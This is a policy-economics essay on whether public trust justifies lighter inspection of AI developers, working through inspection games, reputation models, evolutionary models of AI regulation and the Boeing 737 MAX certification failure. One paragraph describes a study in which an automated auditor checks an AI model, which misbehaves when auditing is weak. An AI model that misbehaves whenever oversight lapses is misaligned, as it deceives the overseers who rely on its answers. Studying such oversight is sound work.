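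Garen and Clark (2015), in *Trust and the Growth of Government*, offer a different explanation of why distrust and large governments go together. They note that the share of Americans who trusted their government most of the time fell from 77% in 1966 to 22% in 2010, while the government grew. In their model, politicians hand out favours in return for political support, which makes the public distrust them. Distrustful citizens cooperate less, which makes ordinary work less productive and lobbying for favours relatively more attractive. The article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, which favours small government. Still, one version of the model shows how a government might lose trust quickly and be unable to regain it simply by going back to its old policies, because there are two equilibria and a country can get stuck in the bad one.

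Whom people trust also matters. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government ...*, analysed 289 national surveys from 113 countries and found that people with more confidence in major companies tended to want less government intervention in the economy. The effect was modest, about as large as the difference between people with only secondary education and those with some higher education. Confidence in the government had no consistent effect. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to stronger support for government intervention?*, had already found in 37 countries that the effect of general trust in other people on support for intervention depends on how much confidence people have in companies and in the state.

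The survey questions in Czeglédi's study were about state ownership, competition and whether people should provide for themselves, which are only loosely related to testing AI models. But if people think about AI in the same way, those who trust OpenAI or Google would want fewer checks, while those who trust the European Commission's AI Office would not. High confidence in the AI Office in an opinion poll would then not be evidence that voters want it to do less.

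Even mild rules can reduce trust in a government if people disagree about the danger. *Externalities and the Erosion of Trust* (Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues, 2023) theorizes that a government that averages everyone's opinions disappoints both the most worried people, who find its rule too lenient, and the least worried, who find it intrusive. An online experiment in four European countries tested this theory after the first Covid-19 lockdowns. Prompting people to think about the pandemic reduced trust in institutions among those less worried about the virus, and trust in other people among those more worried. Since the lockdowns were strict, the experiment is better evidence that strict rules anger the unworried than that lenient rules would anger the worried.

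### If safety costs money

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, when there is no regulation, people choose to be civic only because civic people make a small extra profit, ε. The economists included ε to break ties. They suggest that it could come from working with others over a long period, and they report similar results from a second version of the model, in which cooperating makes civic people more productive.

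Some kinds of AI safety probably pay for themselves. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer legal cases will sell better to lawyers. But customers have little reason to pay extra for months of tests on whether a model could help someone else attack a power company, and a developer that delays a release to run those tests may lose business to a rival. For such hazards, it is more realistic to assume a small cost instead of the small gain.

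The economists do not work through that case, but the result follows from their formulas. Suppose that being civic lowers a person's payoff by 0.01 instead of raising it by ε. In an unregulated society where everyone is civic, each person gets 0.49. Someone who becomes uncivic gets 0.50, and because the society is so large, the harm from one person is spread too thinly to affect the vote. Everyone else can make the same calculation, and the gain from being uncivic is even larger under regulation. So everyone becomes uncivic, society votes for regulation, and each person ends up with −0.63. This bad outcome is the only one left if being civic lowers the payoff at all, however slightly, and telling people to trust one another more would not bring back the unregulated, trusting one.

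One reply is that frontier AI has only a few large developers, and each can affect the vote. A developer may behave well to avoid regulation, which may be one reason six of them signed the voluntary White House accord in September. Suppose there are three equally large developers, the harm falls on the public, being careful still lowers a developer's payoff by 0.01, and regulation would shut the developers down. The public still wants regulation if fewer than 73% of developers are careful. If one of the three is careless, the careful share falls to 67% and the public votes for regulation. By being careless, the developer would lose 0.49 to gain 0.01, so it stays careful.

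The result is different with four developers. If one cuts corners, 75% are still careful, and the public leaves the industry alone. If a second did the same, the share of careful developers would fall to 50% and trigger regulation, so the other three stay careful. This situation is stable, and the careless company profits from its rivals' restraint. The public tolerates this even though the harm from that one company cancels out everything the four earn.

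Having only a few developers therefore makes a good outcome possible again, but does not guarantee it. If the other developers are already careless, regulation is coming anyway, and the remaining developer gains nothing by being careful. What the companies expect of one another then matters as much as the public's trust in them.

The reply also depends on voters finding out that a company has cut corners. Voters in the model always know how many people are civic, but a real developer might skip a test without anybody outside the company noticing. It would then save the 0.01 at no risk. Economists study this problem with inspection games. The fear of regulation can keep a developer careful only if somebody checks it often enough for the public to learn whether it has cut corners.

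### Policies that depend on trust

Strict laws might also weaken people's reasons to be trustworthy. In *Public Trust, The Law, and Financial Investment*, Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2008) imagine clients who hand their savings to investment advisers. Each adviser first decides whether to take on the personal burden of being trustworthy. This burden is lighter for advisers with good connections, who can serve clients more easily and would be more embarrassed to fail them. Trustworthy advisers do their best, while the others do only what the law requires. After the first round, everyone can see which advisers succeeded, and clients decide how much money to give each adviser in the second. Advisers keep a share of the money as a fee, so a good record is valuable to them.

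Suppose that an investment pays 1 if it succeeds, that a quarter of advisers are trustworthy, and that trustworthy advisers succeed half the time. Under a weak law, the other advisers succeed only 5% of the time. Using the economists' formulas, a client should put the chance that an adviser is trustworthy at 77% if the adviser has succeeded and 15% if not. She would give the successful adviser 0.40 to invest and the unsuccessful one 0.12. Under a stricter law that makes untrustworthy advisers succeed 25% of the time, she would give them 0.35 and 0.30. The extra amount that a successful adviser receives falls from 0.28 to about 0.05, so fewer advisers will pay to become trustworthy.

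Law and trust are substitutes in this case. In one of the economists' examples, no adviser chooses to be trustworthy once the law forces untrustworthy advisers to succeed 16% as often as trustworthy ones. As the law approaches that point, clients invest less in total, because they lose more from the decline in trustworthiness than they gain from legal protection. A very strict law would still protect clients fully, but it might be too expensive to enforce.

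In societies where few advisers can easily become trustworthy, there can also be an equilibrium with less trust, in which law and trust are complements, meaning that a stricter law makes more advisers trustworthy. In this equilibrium, the government should always regulate beyond the minimum. In the high-trust equilibrium, it should regulate less, and if investments are promising enough, it should reject even regulation that would cost it nothing.

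This model gives the best reason of the group to match light regulation to high trust. But its result holds only because everyone sees which advisers succeed. Where disasters are rare, a few years without one are weak evidence of safety, so a careful AI developer would gain almost nothing from its good record. Published test results could give customers better evidence, but somebody would have to run the tests and make sure they were honest.

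Carlin and colleagues also show that trust cannot become complete in their model. If 95% of advisers are trustworthy, clients mostly blame failure on bad luck, and give a successful adviser 0.50 and an unsuccessful one 0.46. If all advisers were trustworthy, a good record would bring no reward, and some would no longer find it worthwhile to be trustworthy. A complete lack of trust, however, is always an equilibrium. When clients are sure that every adviser is untrustworthy, they attribute success to luck, so no adviser can gain by being trustworthy.

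Trust in the government itself can have the opposite effect on policy. Lukyanov and Ablyatifov (2025), in *Government Reputation in Ramsey Taxation*, study how much a government should tax when citizens are unsure whether it will spend the money on public services or divert it. They find that the government should not tax at all below a certain level of trust, and that above this level taxes should rise with trust.

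For example, suppose that a country produces 2 and that the last unit people consume is worth 1 divided by the amount they consume. A unit of tax is worth the probability that the government is honest. Without taxes, people consume 2 and the last unit is worth 0.5, so taxing them makes sense only if trust is above 50%. If trust is 80%, the government should leave people with 1.25 and spend 0.75 on public services. (The full model also allows for the effect of taxes on how much people work.)

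Public services also give citizens evidence of the government's honesty, so taxing becomes worthwhile at a somewhat lower level of trust than the example suggests. Audits and outside verification make that evidence clearer, which lowers the threshold further. The economists advise governments that people distrust to "do less but verify more".

Trust is not self-fulfilling in this model because the government's honesty changes at random, whatever citizens believe, and citizens base their trust on evidence. Each level of trust also has only one best amount of tax revenue. The model implies that a government should do more when people trust it more. If an AI regulator is like a tax authority in this respect, public confidence in it would be a reason to give it more inspectors and stronger powers, since people could expect it to use them well. The argument for light scrutiny would need the public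 to trust the developers, which is separate from trusting the regulator.

Central banks may have a similar reason to become more open as trust in them grows. *Dynamic interaction between public trust and central bank communication* (Zhang, Cui and Jin, 2025) simulates an economy in which people pay more attention to a central bank's statements when they trust it, and adjust their trust according to whether the bank has done what it said it would. In the simulation, revealing too little makes the bank's statements hard to interpret, while revealing too much overwhelms people with information and makes it harder for the bank to stay consistent. But while trust is high and stable, revealing more makes people considerably better off. When trust fluctuates, the bank does best to keep adjusting how much it reveals.

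## What a developer does when it is trusted and not inspected

In several of the models above, people eventually see who behaved well, but in inspection games they find out only by inspecting. Trust without inspection is hard to sustain in these games, because the trusted party has no reason to do work that only an inspection would reveal.

### The inspection game

Suppose a developer must run a long set of safety tests before each release. It saves 2 by skipping some of them, but faces a penalty of 10 if the regulator inspects the release and finds tests missing. The regulator loses 1 whenever it inspects, and gains 20 in public credit and future budgets if it catches a violation. Each side must choose before seeing what the other does.

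| | Developer runs all the tests | Developer skips some |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator 0, developer 2 |
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, developer 0 | Regulator 19, developer −8 |

None of the boxes is an equilibrium, because in each one either the developer or the regulator would do better by switching. Someone who favours light scrutiny wants the top left box, with full compliance and no inspections, but a developer that expects no inspection gains 2 by skipping tests. If the developer skips tests, the regulator does better by inspecting. If the regulator is sure to inspect, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator would then save 1 by not inspecting.

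In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do. If the regulator inspects a share q of releases, the developer gains 2 − 10q on average by skipping tests, which is zero when q is 20%. The developer would always skip tests if inspections were less frequent than that, and never if they were more frequent. If the developer skips tests for a share v of releases, the regulator gains 20v − 1 on average from an inspection, which is zero when v is 5%. So the regulator inspects 20% of releases and the developer skips tests for 5%.

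The violation rate thus depends on the regulator's payoffs, while the inspection rate depends on the developer's. In the standard version of the game, which *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) takes as its starting point, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the regulator's reward for catching a violation. Heavier fines therefore don't reduce violations. If the penalty rose to 40, inspecting 5% of releases would be enough to deter the developer, so the regulator would cut inspections to 5% and the violation rate would stay the same.

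Now suppose the public comes to trust developers so much that it loses interest in violations. Catching one no longer makes the news or helps the regulator's budget, so a catch is worth only 5 to the regulator. The developer's payoffs are unchanged, so the inspection rate stays at 20%. But inspecting is now worthwhile for the regulator only once the violation rate reaches 20%, so violations rise to that level. The results for 1,000 releases are as follows.

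| Value of a catch to the regulator | Inspections | Violations | Violations caught | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Less than 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first two rows have the same number of inspections but differ fourfold in catches, so someone who counted only catches might even think the regulator had become four times as effective.

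Trust might raise the reward for catching a violation, and so reduce violations, because exposing a company that everybody admires could make an inspector's career. But a regulator that has vouched for a company embarrasses itself too when it exposes that company. Japan's nuclear regulators were reluctant to admit that plants needed improving, which suggests that this embarrassment can matter a good deal.

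In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same game to an AI model and an automated auditor that checks its answers. They too find that stronger penalties weaken the incentive to audit. In their version, good behaviour without auditing is an equilibrium only if the model gains nothing by misbehaving. They also note that players who learn gradually may never settle into the mixed equilibrium. When they instead kept adjusting the rewards during training, a small model produced up to 52% fewer false answers to programming problems.

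A regulator could end the violations by binding itself to inspect 21% of releases whatever happened. The developer would then lose 0.1 on average by skipping tests, so it would always comply. But the regulator would spend 0.21 per release and never catch a violation, so it would be tempted to stop inspecting. It would also have a weak case for asking legislators for forty more inspectors, because the ones it had would have found nothing.

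Restarting inspections may be expensive for a regulator that has stopped. Dilmé and Garrett mention the US Federal Trade Commission, which had to pay for a new forensics laboratory, experts and equipment before it could pursue large companies over privacy in the late 2000s. Suppose that restarting costs 3, on top of the 1 for the inspection itself. In a single round of the game, a regulator that everyone knows to be idle resumes inspections only if the violation rate is at least 20%, compared with 5% for one that never stopped.

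When the game has many rounds, firms learn from a conviction that the regulator is active, and they behave better for a while. As time passes without another, they come to suspect that the inspectors have gone, and violations return to their old level. Dilmé and Garrett cite evidence that paper mills polluted less after the US environmental regulator had fined other mills nearby.

Their regulator wants to catch offenders. If it wanted only to prevent offences, there would also be equilibria in which it never inspected. Firms that believed enforcement was pointless would ignore any conviction, so the regulator would gain nothing by obtaining one, and the firms' belief would be self-fulfilling.

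### How high trust runs down

The game so far treats each release separately. In practice, a developer that builds a good safety team keeps it for some time, and a regulator that inspects the team stays confident in it for some time too. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies how such confidence rises and falls. Its examples are foreign aid and distant suppliers, but the two parties could equally be a regulator and an AI developer.

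The developer's safety practices are either good or bad, and they start out good. Every so often there is a shock, such as the best engineers leaving or a new kind of model making the old tests useless. The chance that practices are good after a shock equals the developer's effort at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Practices then stay the same until the next shock. Effort is costly to the developer, and nobody else can see it.

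The developer benefits for as long as the regulator approves its models. The regulator benefits from approving them if the developer's practices are good and loses if they are bad, but it must pay for an inspection to find out which. It cannot impose fines, so its only sanction is to withhold approval. It also cannot commit in advance to any schedule of inspections or approvals.

If p is the regulator's confidence that practices are good, and shocks arrive at a rate λ, then between inspections

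rate of change of p = λ × (effort − p)

Here "effort" means the effort the regulator expects, which in equilibrium is also the effort the developer makes. Confidence rises towards 100% with full effort and falls towards zero with none.

Suppose that approval is worth 1 a year to the regulator when practices are good, and costs it 4 a year when they are bad. Approving then brings p − 4 × (1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if confidence is above 80%. Suppose also that there is a shock every two years on average, so that λ is 0.5, and that an inspection has just found good practices. If the developer now makes no effort, confidence after t years is

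p = e^(−0.5t)

It falls to 80% when t = ln(1.25) / 0.5, which is about 0.45 years, or a little over five months.

| Time since a clean inspection | Confidence without effort | Value of approval, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 88% | 0.41 |
| 5.4 months | 80% | 0.00 |
| 12 months | 61% | −0.97 |
| 24 months | 37% | −2.16 |

A regulator that relied on the same inspection for a whole year would, by the end of it, be losing almost as much as it had gained at the start. At two shocks a year, which may be closer to the pace of frontier AI, confidence would fall to 80% in about six weeks.

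Achim and Knoepfle derive from their model that a developer makes no effort just after a clean inspection. Good practices benefit the developer only if they last until the next inspection, so its incentive to make an effort grows as the inspection approaches. If effort were worthwhile early on, it would be even more worthwhile later, and the developer would make full effort throughout. Confidence would then never fall far enough for the regulator to inspect, and without inspections the effort would bring no reward. So the developer shirks while trust is high enough for the regulator not to inspect, and trust declines.

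This is the first of three regions. The economists call it "blind trust" because the regulator approves without inspecting, even as its confidence falls. In the second region, oversight, its confidence is lower and it inspects. In the third, "blind distrust", its confidence is lowest and it neither approves nor inspects.

The regulator starts inspecting before confidence falls to 80%. Suppose an inspection costs 0.05 and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. If the developer values approval highly enough, the economists' equations have a solution in which the regulator starts inspecting at random when confidence falls to about 90%, less than three months after the last clean inspection. The developer responds with some effort, and with more as confidence falls further. Confidence then levels off just above 84%, and the regulator keeps approving until an inspection finds something wrong.

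If the inspection finds good practices, confidence returns to 100% and the developer relaxes again. If it finds bad ones, confidence drops to zero and the regulator withdraws its approval. The developer may then give up because it expects no further inspections, which gives the regulator no reason to inspect and ends the relationship. Or the developer may work as hard as it can. In the example, confidence would then climb to about 36% after eleven months, and the regulator would consider another inspection worth paying for.

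Both outcomes can be equilibria under the same conditions, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. At high trust, by contrast, the developer and the regulator can behave in only one way in any equilibrium where the developer ever makes an effort. This is because the regulator wants to inspect less when the developer has made more effort, and the developer wants to make less effort when the regulator inspects less. After a failure, more past effort makes the regulator want to inspect more, because an inspection is then more likely to find good practices and allow approvals to resume.

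So expectations matter in this model, but at the wrong end for an argument that confidence justifies light scrutiny. They can help a developer in disgrace to recover, but they cannot keep an uninspected developer careful. (For some costs, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer never makes an effort and the regulator inspects periodically or not at all.)

Achim and Knoepfle cite foreign aid as evidence for their account. Researchers have described cycles in Kenya and Pakistan in which corruption grew until donors froze aid, the government carried out reforms, and the aid resumed. These cycles fit the model well, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism because so many other things affect relations between donors and governments.

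The economists also ask what happens if the developer can report on its own practices. Reports are useful after a failure, because the developer announces when it has put things right and the regulator, which then inspects at once, wastes fewer visits. Some announcements are false, but the regulator finds this out immediately. Reports are useless while trust is high, since a developer that enjoys being left alone would report whatever kept the inspectors away.

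### When cheaper inspections backfire

One result of the model seems to support light scrutiny. If inspections become cheaper, the regulator inspects more often, and the developer is left alone for shorter periods. Those periods are part of the reward for a good record, so if they become too short, the developer may decide that approval isn't worth the effort and stop trying. A new automated test that made audits of AI models much cheaper could therefore, in principle, make developers less careful.

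This probably doesn't happen often. Achim and Knoepfle find that cheaper oversight generally goes with more effort, and their proof of the opposite covers a developer that values approval barely enough to make any effort. A large developer that would lose access to the whole European market probably values approval more than that. The result also assumes that the regulator decides from day to day whether to inspect. If the regulator could commit to a fixed rate of inspection, the developer could always make an effort and the regulator could always approve.

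Fines can also help. In an earlier paper, *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021; Achim then used the name Wagner), the same two economists describe a regulator that can penalise a developer but still cannot commit itself to inspecting. They find an equilibrium in which the developer always makes its best effort and admits every lapse, and the regulator inspects on a regular schedule that the developer knows. The regulator keeps to the schedule because, if it missed a visit, the developer would conclude that it had stopped paying attention and begin to shirk.

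This equilibrium is one of the more hopeful in this literature, because confidence in the regulator sustains good behaviour. The developer behaves well because it is confident that an inspector will come, so cancelling visits to save money would end the equilibrium. Safety practices must also change slowly enough for periodic visits to catch a lapse, because a developer that could skip its tests and restore everything within a day would have less to fear from an inspection.

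### Inspections that taper off

One good reason to inspect a developer less over time is that it may have turned out to be honest. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models this with some companies that never cheat and others that cheat when they benefit from it. The regulator does not know which kind it faces. Its inspections are public, but the company's conduct stays hidden unless the regulator inspects. Each clean inspection makes the regulator more confident that the company is honest, and once it is confident enough, it stops inspecting.

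Suppose that half of all companies are honest and that the others cheat 40% of the time. After n clean inspections, the chance that a company is honest is

1 / (1 + 0.6ⁿ)

That is 63% after one inspection, 82% after three and 93% after five. A regulator that wanted to be 90% sure could stop after the fifth.

But a company that cheats may well behave better when it expects an inspection. If it cheats only 10% of the time during inspections, a regulator that sees five clean ones can be just 63% sure the company is honest, and would need to see 21 to be 90% sure. If the company never cheats while inspections last, the regulator learns nothing from them about how it will behave afterwards.

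The company also learns about the regulator. In Lukyanov's model, the company starts out unsure whether the regulator always checks. The first time the regulator publicly decides not to check, the company knows that it does not always check. A government that announced a policy of light scrutiny would reveal this to every developer at once.

The amount of checking needed to deter a company depends on how much it cares about the future. In a simple version of the model, a company that cheats gains B today, but if it is caught it loses B in every later period. If it values each period at 90% of the one before, those later losses are worth 9B today, and an 11% chance of inspection is enough to deter it. At 80%, they are worth only 4B, and the chance has to be 25%. A developer that thinks the next few months will decide whether it beats its rivals would need even more frequent inspections.

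Lukyanov predicts that detected cheating will cluster after a burst of inspections. If so, a run of scandals just after a government hires more inspectors would be poor evidence that companies were behaving worse. He suggests ways to test such predictions with audit data but has not yet done so.

Lukyanov's model and that of Achim and Knoepfle differ on how reliable a clean record is after a long gap between inspections. In Lukyanov's model, an honest company stays honest forever, so the regulator's confidence doesn't decline between inspections. In the other model, good practices can deteriorate at any time. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for frontier developers, which change their models, staff and owners so often that a clean record from two years ago may no longer describe the company.

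### The Boeing 737 MAX

Wagner and Knoepfle open their paper with the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software known as MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one of two sensors on the outside of the plane. In October 2018 a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

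The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017 but had left much of the work to Boeing. American law allows the agency to appoint a manufacturer's employees to check the manufacturer's own designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA has used such arrangements for more than fifty years, and expanded them in a programme it set up in 2005. Companies were meant to handle familiar, low-risk items so that the FAA could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

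The most detailed account of what happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. Several investigations concluded that the FAA should have kept some of these tasks.

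The industry's safety record made this look reasonable. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee's staff argue that this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Two months before the first crash, the FAA boasted in a fact sheet that the fatality rate had fallen by 95% in twenty years. Its acting head was still citing the record in May 2019, after both crashes.

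The FAA delegated partly out of complacency, but also because planes had become more complicated, the agency was short of staff, and manufacturers wanted faster approvals. In 2012 Congress had told the FAA to work with the industry on problems in its certification process, and the agency responded in part by expanding delegation. So inspections did taper off as Lukyanov predicts, but trust in Boeing explains only part of the change.

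The inspectors worked for Boeing while acting for the FAA, and in an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases where they raised a safety problem inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In some cases FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

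A later audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general said Boeing and the FAA had still followed the established certification process. World of Aviation, citing the same audit, reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

The FAA's penalties were too small to make up for the lack of inspections. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement cases against Boeing, over problems including tools left inside planes and certification records that subcontractors had falsified. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The House committee's staff compare this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion from 2010 to 2015. In the inspection game, a $12 million fine cannot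 deter a shortcut that saves more than $12 million, even if the regulator always catches it.

The crashes themselves cost Boeing far more, with operating losses that Wagner and Knoepfle put at over $20 billion. But a possible $20 billion loss deters managers from taking a shortcut worth $100 million only if they think the shortcut has at least a 0.5% chance of causing it. After a decade with almost no fatal accidents, they may well think the chance is lower.

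There are two reasons not to take the comparison with the inspection game too far. First, much of what went wrong looks like error. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react quickly, and they may have believed this. Achim and Knoepfle's account of practices that decay unless people work to maintain them explains such errors better than a calculated decision to cheat does. Second, flying became steadily safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so a defender of light scrutiny could fairly argue that one bad plane does not show that the whole system is bad.

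The second point is serious, but light inspection was never the only check on aircraft makers. When a plane crashes, everybody knows, independent investigators publish the cause, and airlines stop buying. In the models above, the regulator learns nothing without an inspection. Aviation has a second source of evidence that is hard to suppress, though it comes only after people have died. The fault in the 737 MAX became public after 17 months of passenger flights. If a weakness in an AI model helps someone plan an attack, it might leave no evidence for investigators to examine.

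### Why other countries relied on the FAA, and then stopped

Regulators elsewhere had also approved the 737 MAX. Under the usual international arrangement, the country where a manufacturer designs a plane certifies it, and other countries accept most of that work instead of repeating it. This saves effort, since few countries have enough specialists to examine an airliner's software in detail. The FAA also had an exceptionally good reputation, and AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* refers to its "long-established primacy" among the world's aviation authorities. But the arrangement meant that foreign regulators were relying on the FAA's knowledge of a system that the FAA did not understand, and the FAA was relying on Boeing.

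That reliance survived the first crash but broke down within days of the second. Other countries had usually waited for the FAA before acting on a major American airliner. This time China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA kept it flying until 13 March.

The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine its work. According to Bellamy (2019), the panel included officials from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, alongside the FAA and NASA. It delivered its findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved,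 to judge Boeing's proposals for certifying it properly. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the plane.

People inside the system had already seen signs of these problems. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors. A month before the FAA certified the plane, unions representing its staff warned about its ability to oversee Boeing. Foreign regulators could have read some of these warnings, but they seem to have judged the FAA by its results, with little evidence of how closely it was inspecting. Those results were excellent until the plane crashed, and until then they kept confirming the regulators' confidence.

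After the crashes, foreign regulators did more of the reviewing themselves. European officials insisted on their own review of Boeing's changes and let the plane return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. Good Morning America reported that authorities and flight crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU also met in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposed pilot training.

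Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This happened while many people were watching, during the process meant to show that the plane was safe to fly again. A foreign regulator that had gone back to taking the FAA's word would have had no way of knowing about Boeing's influence.

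## Trust that depends on how well the regulator works

Foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgment only after two crashes gave them evidence against it. Their trust was still conditional, because blind trust would have continued whatever the FAA's record. Several recent models of AI governance depend on this difference. In them, the public can punish a lazy regulator by refusing to use the products it oversees.

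### Copying whoever does better

The models use evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to explain animal behaviour. Nobody in such a model works out the best plan. From time to time, people compare themselves with others in the same position and copy those who are doing better, so that successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones shrink, as the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* explains. If a share x of people do A and the rest do B, the standard equation is

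rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff from A − payoff from B)

A state is stable if a few people who try something else do worse than everyone around them, so that their numbers shrink again.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applies this to three large groups. Users either trust an AI product and use it, or stay away. Developers either comply with safety rules or cut corners. Regulators either enforce the rules or do nothing.

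In the main numerical examples, a user gains 4 from a safe product, a developer gains 4 from each user, and a regulator gets 4 in funding only if people use AI. Complying costs a developer 0.5. Enforcing costs a regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes a developer, who then loses 1.5. An unsafe product is worth w times as much to its user as a safe one, so the user gains 0.8 if w is 0.2 and loses 0.4 if w is −0.1. When the user trusts, the payoffs are as follows.

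| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Enforces | 4w | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cuts corners | Does nothing | 4w | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, the user gets 0, and the others receive nothing and lose whatever they spent on complying or enforcing.

Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, and z the share of regulators who enforce. The three growth equations are then

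rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × 4 × [y + w(1 − y)]

rate of change of y = y(1 − y) × (1.5xz − 0.5)

rate of change of z = z(1 − z) × [−0.5 − 0.5x(1 − y)]

The bracket in the last equation is always negative. A regulator that enforces pays for it and gets the same funding as one that doesn't, so enforcement dies out. Developers then face no penalty, so compliance dies out too. Raising the penalty makes no difference because no regulators are left to enforce it.

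Whether users end up trusting AI depends on w, which sets how unsafe AI affects them. If unsafe AI harms them, they stay away, and the model settles with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. If unsafe AI still benefits them a little, they all use it, although no developer complies and no regulator enforces. Trust then lasts without safety, and an opinion poll would find that everybody trusted AI. Users get 0.8 instead of the 4 they would get from safe AI, but none of them can make products safe alone, and they would get nothing by staying away. Developers and regulators each get 4 and have no reason to change.

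### Can regulators stop once everyone complies?

A defender of light scrutiny would hope for a different state, in which users trust, developers comply and regulators do not need to enforce. Alalawi and colleagues consider this state in an extension of their model, where the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. Their 2024 preprint lists it as stable when unsafe AI harms users and complying costs less than the penalty. If they were right, this would be good evidence that enforcement can fade once it has made developers comply.

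But their own formula gives the opposite answer. To test whether the state is stable, they calculate how fast a few people who deviate from it would multiply (mathematicians call these growth rates eigenvalues). For developers, the growth rate is

(1 − 2y) × (−c + uxz)

where c is the cost of complying and u is the penalty. When everybody trusts and complies and nobody enforces, x and y are 1 and z is 0, so the formula gives (−1) × (−c), which is c. With the numbers above, the growth rates are:

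| Who deviates | Growth rate of deviators |
|---|---|
| Users who stop trusting | −4 |
| Developers who start cutting corners | +0.5 |
| Regulators who start enforcing | −0.5 |

A single positive rate is enough to make the state unstable. The mistake seems to come from counting a penalty that nobody would impose. Developers weigh the cost of complying against the penalty only if somebody might impose it. A few lines earlier, the preprint correctly calls the same state unstable when unsafe AI benefits users. The developers' formula does not depend on whether users benefit, so the state must also be unstable when they don't.

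The abstract of the journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), recommends rewarding regulators or making users' trust conditional. Neither recommendation needs the mistaken claim.

The state can look stable for a long time. If one developer in a thousand starts cutting corners, the share doing so doubles about every 1.4 units of the model's time and takes almost 14 units to reach half. An observer after five units would see 99% of developers complying without any enforcement.

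Users are also slow to notice. They keep trusting as long as the average product is worth using, and with w at −0.1 it is worth using until fewer than 9% of developers comply. If an unsafe product did as much harm as a safe one did good, trust would start to fall when compliance dropped below 50%. For trust to start falling at 90% compliance, an unsafe product would have to do nine times as much harm as a safe one did good.

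Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers brings enforcement back, but only after safety has declined. Suppose that a catch earns the regulator a net 1.5. Enforcement then becomes worthwhile when more than a third of developers are cutting corners. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, developers do better by complying, and when most of them comply, regulators have little left to catch and stop enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues find this cycle in their simulations, with users trusting throughout. The equations imply that, averaged over a full cycle, a third of developers cut corners and a third of regulators enforce. As in the inspection game, the violation rate depends on how much the regulator gains from a catch.

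### Users who walk away

In the version of the model with conditional trust, users know whether a regulator enforces, and they do not use products overseen by one that doesn't. This changes what a regulator loses by doing nothing. When developers comply, its payoffs are:

| | Users trust blindly | Users trust only regulators that enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator enforces, at a cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
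| Regulator does nothing | 4 | 0 |

A regulator that does nothing gains 0.5 if users trust it blindly, but loses 3.5 if their trust depends on how well it works. With these discerning users, trust, compliance and enforcement sustain one another. If a few users stop trusting, their group has a growth rate of −4. The rate is −1 for developers who cut corners and −3.5 for regulators who stop enforcing. All three rates are negative, so each group shrinks and the state is stable.

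The same society can also get stuck with no trust. If nobody uses AI, a regulator loses 0.5 by enforcing and a developer loses 0.5 by complying, so regulators don't enforce, developers don't comply, and users have no reason to start using AI. If regulators aren't rewarded for catching violations, a regulator benefits from enforcing once about 14% of users would trust a regulator that enforced. But even when every regulator enforces, a developer benefits from complying only if at least a third of users would trust such a regulator. Expectations therefore matter, as they did for the hypothetical regulator whose reports were accurate only if enough people heeded them.

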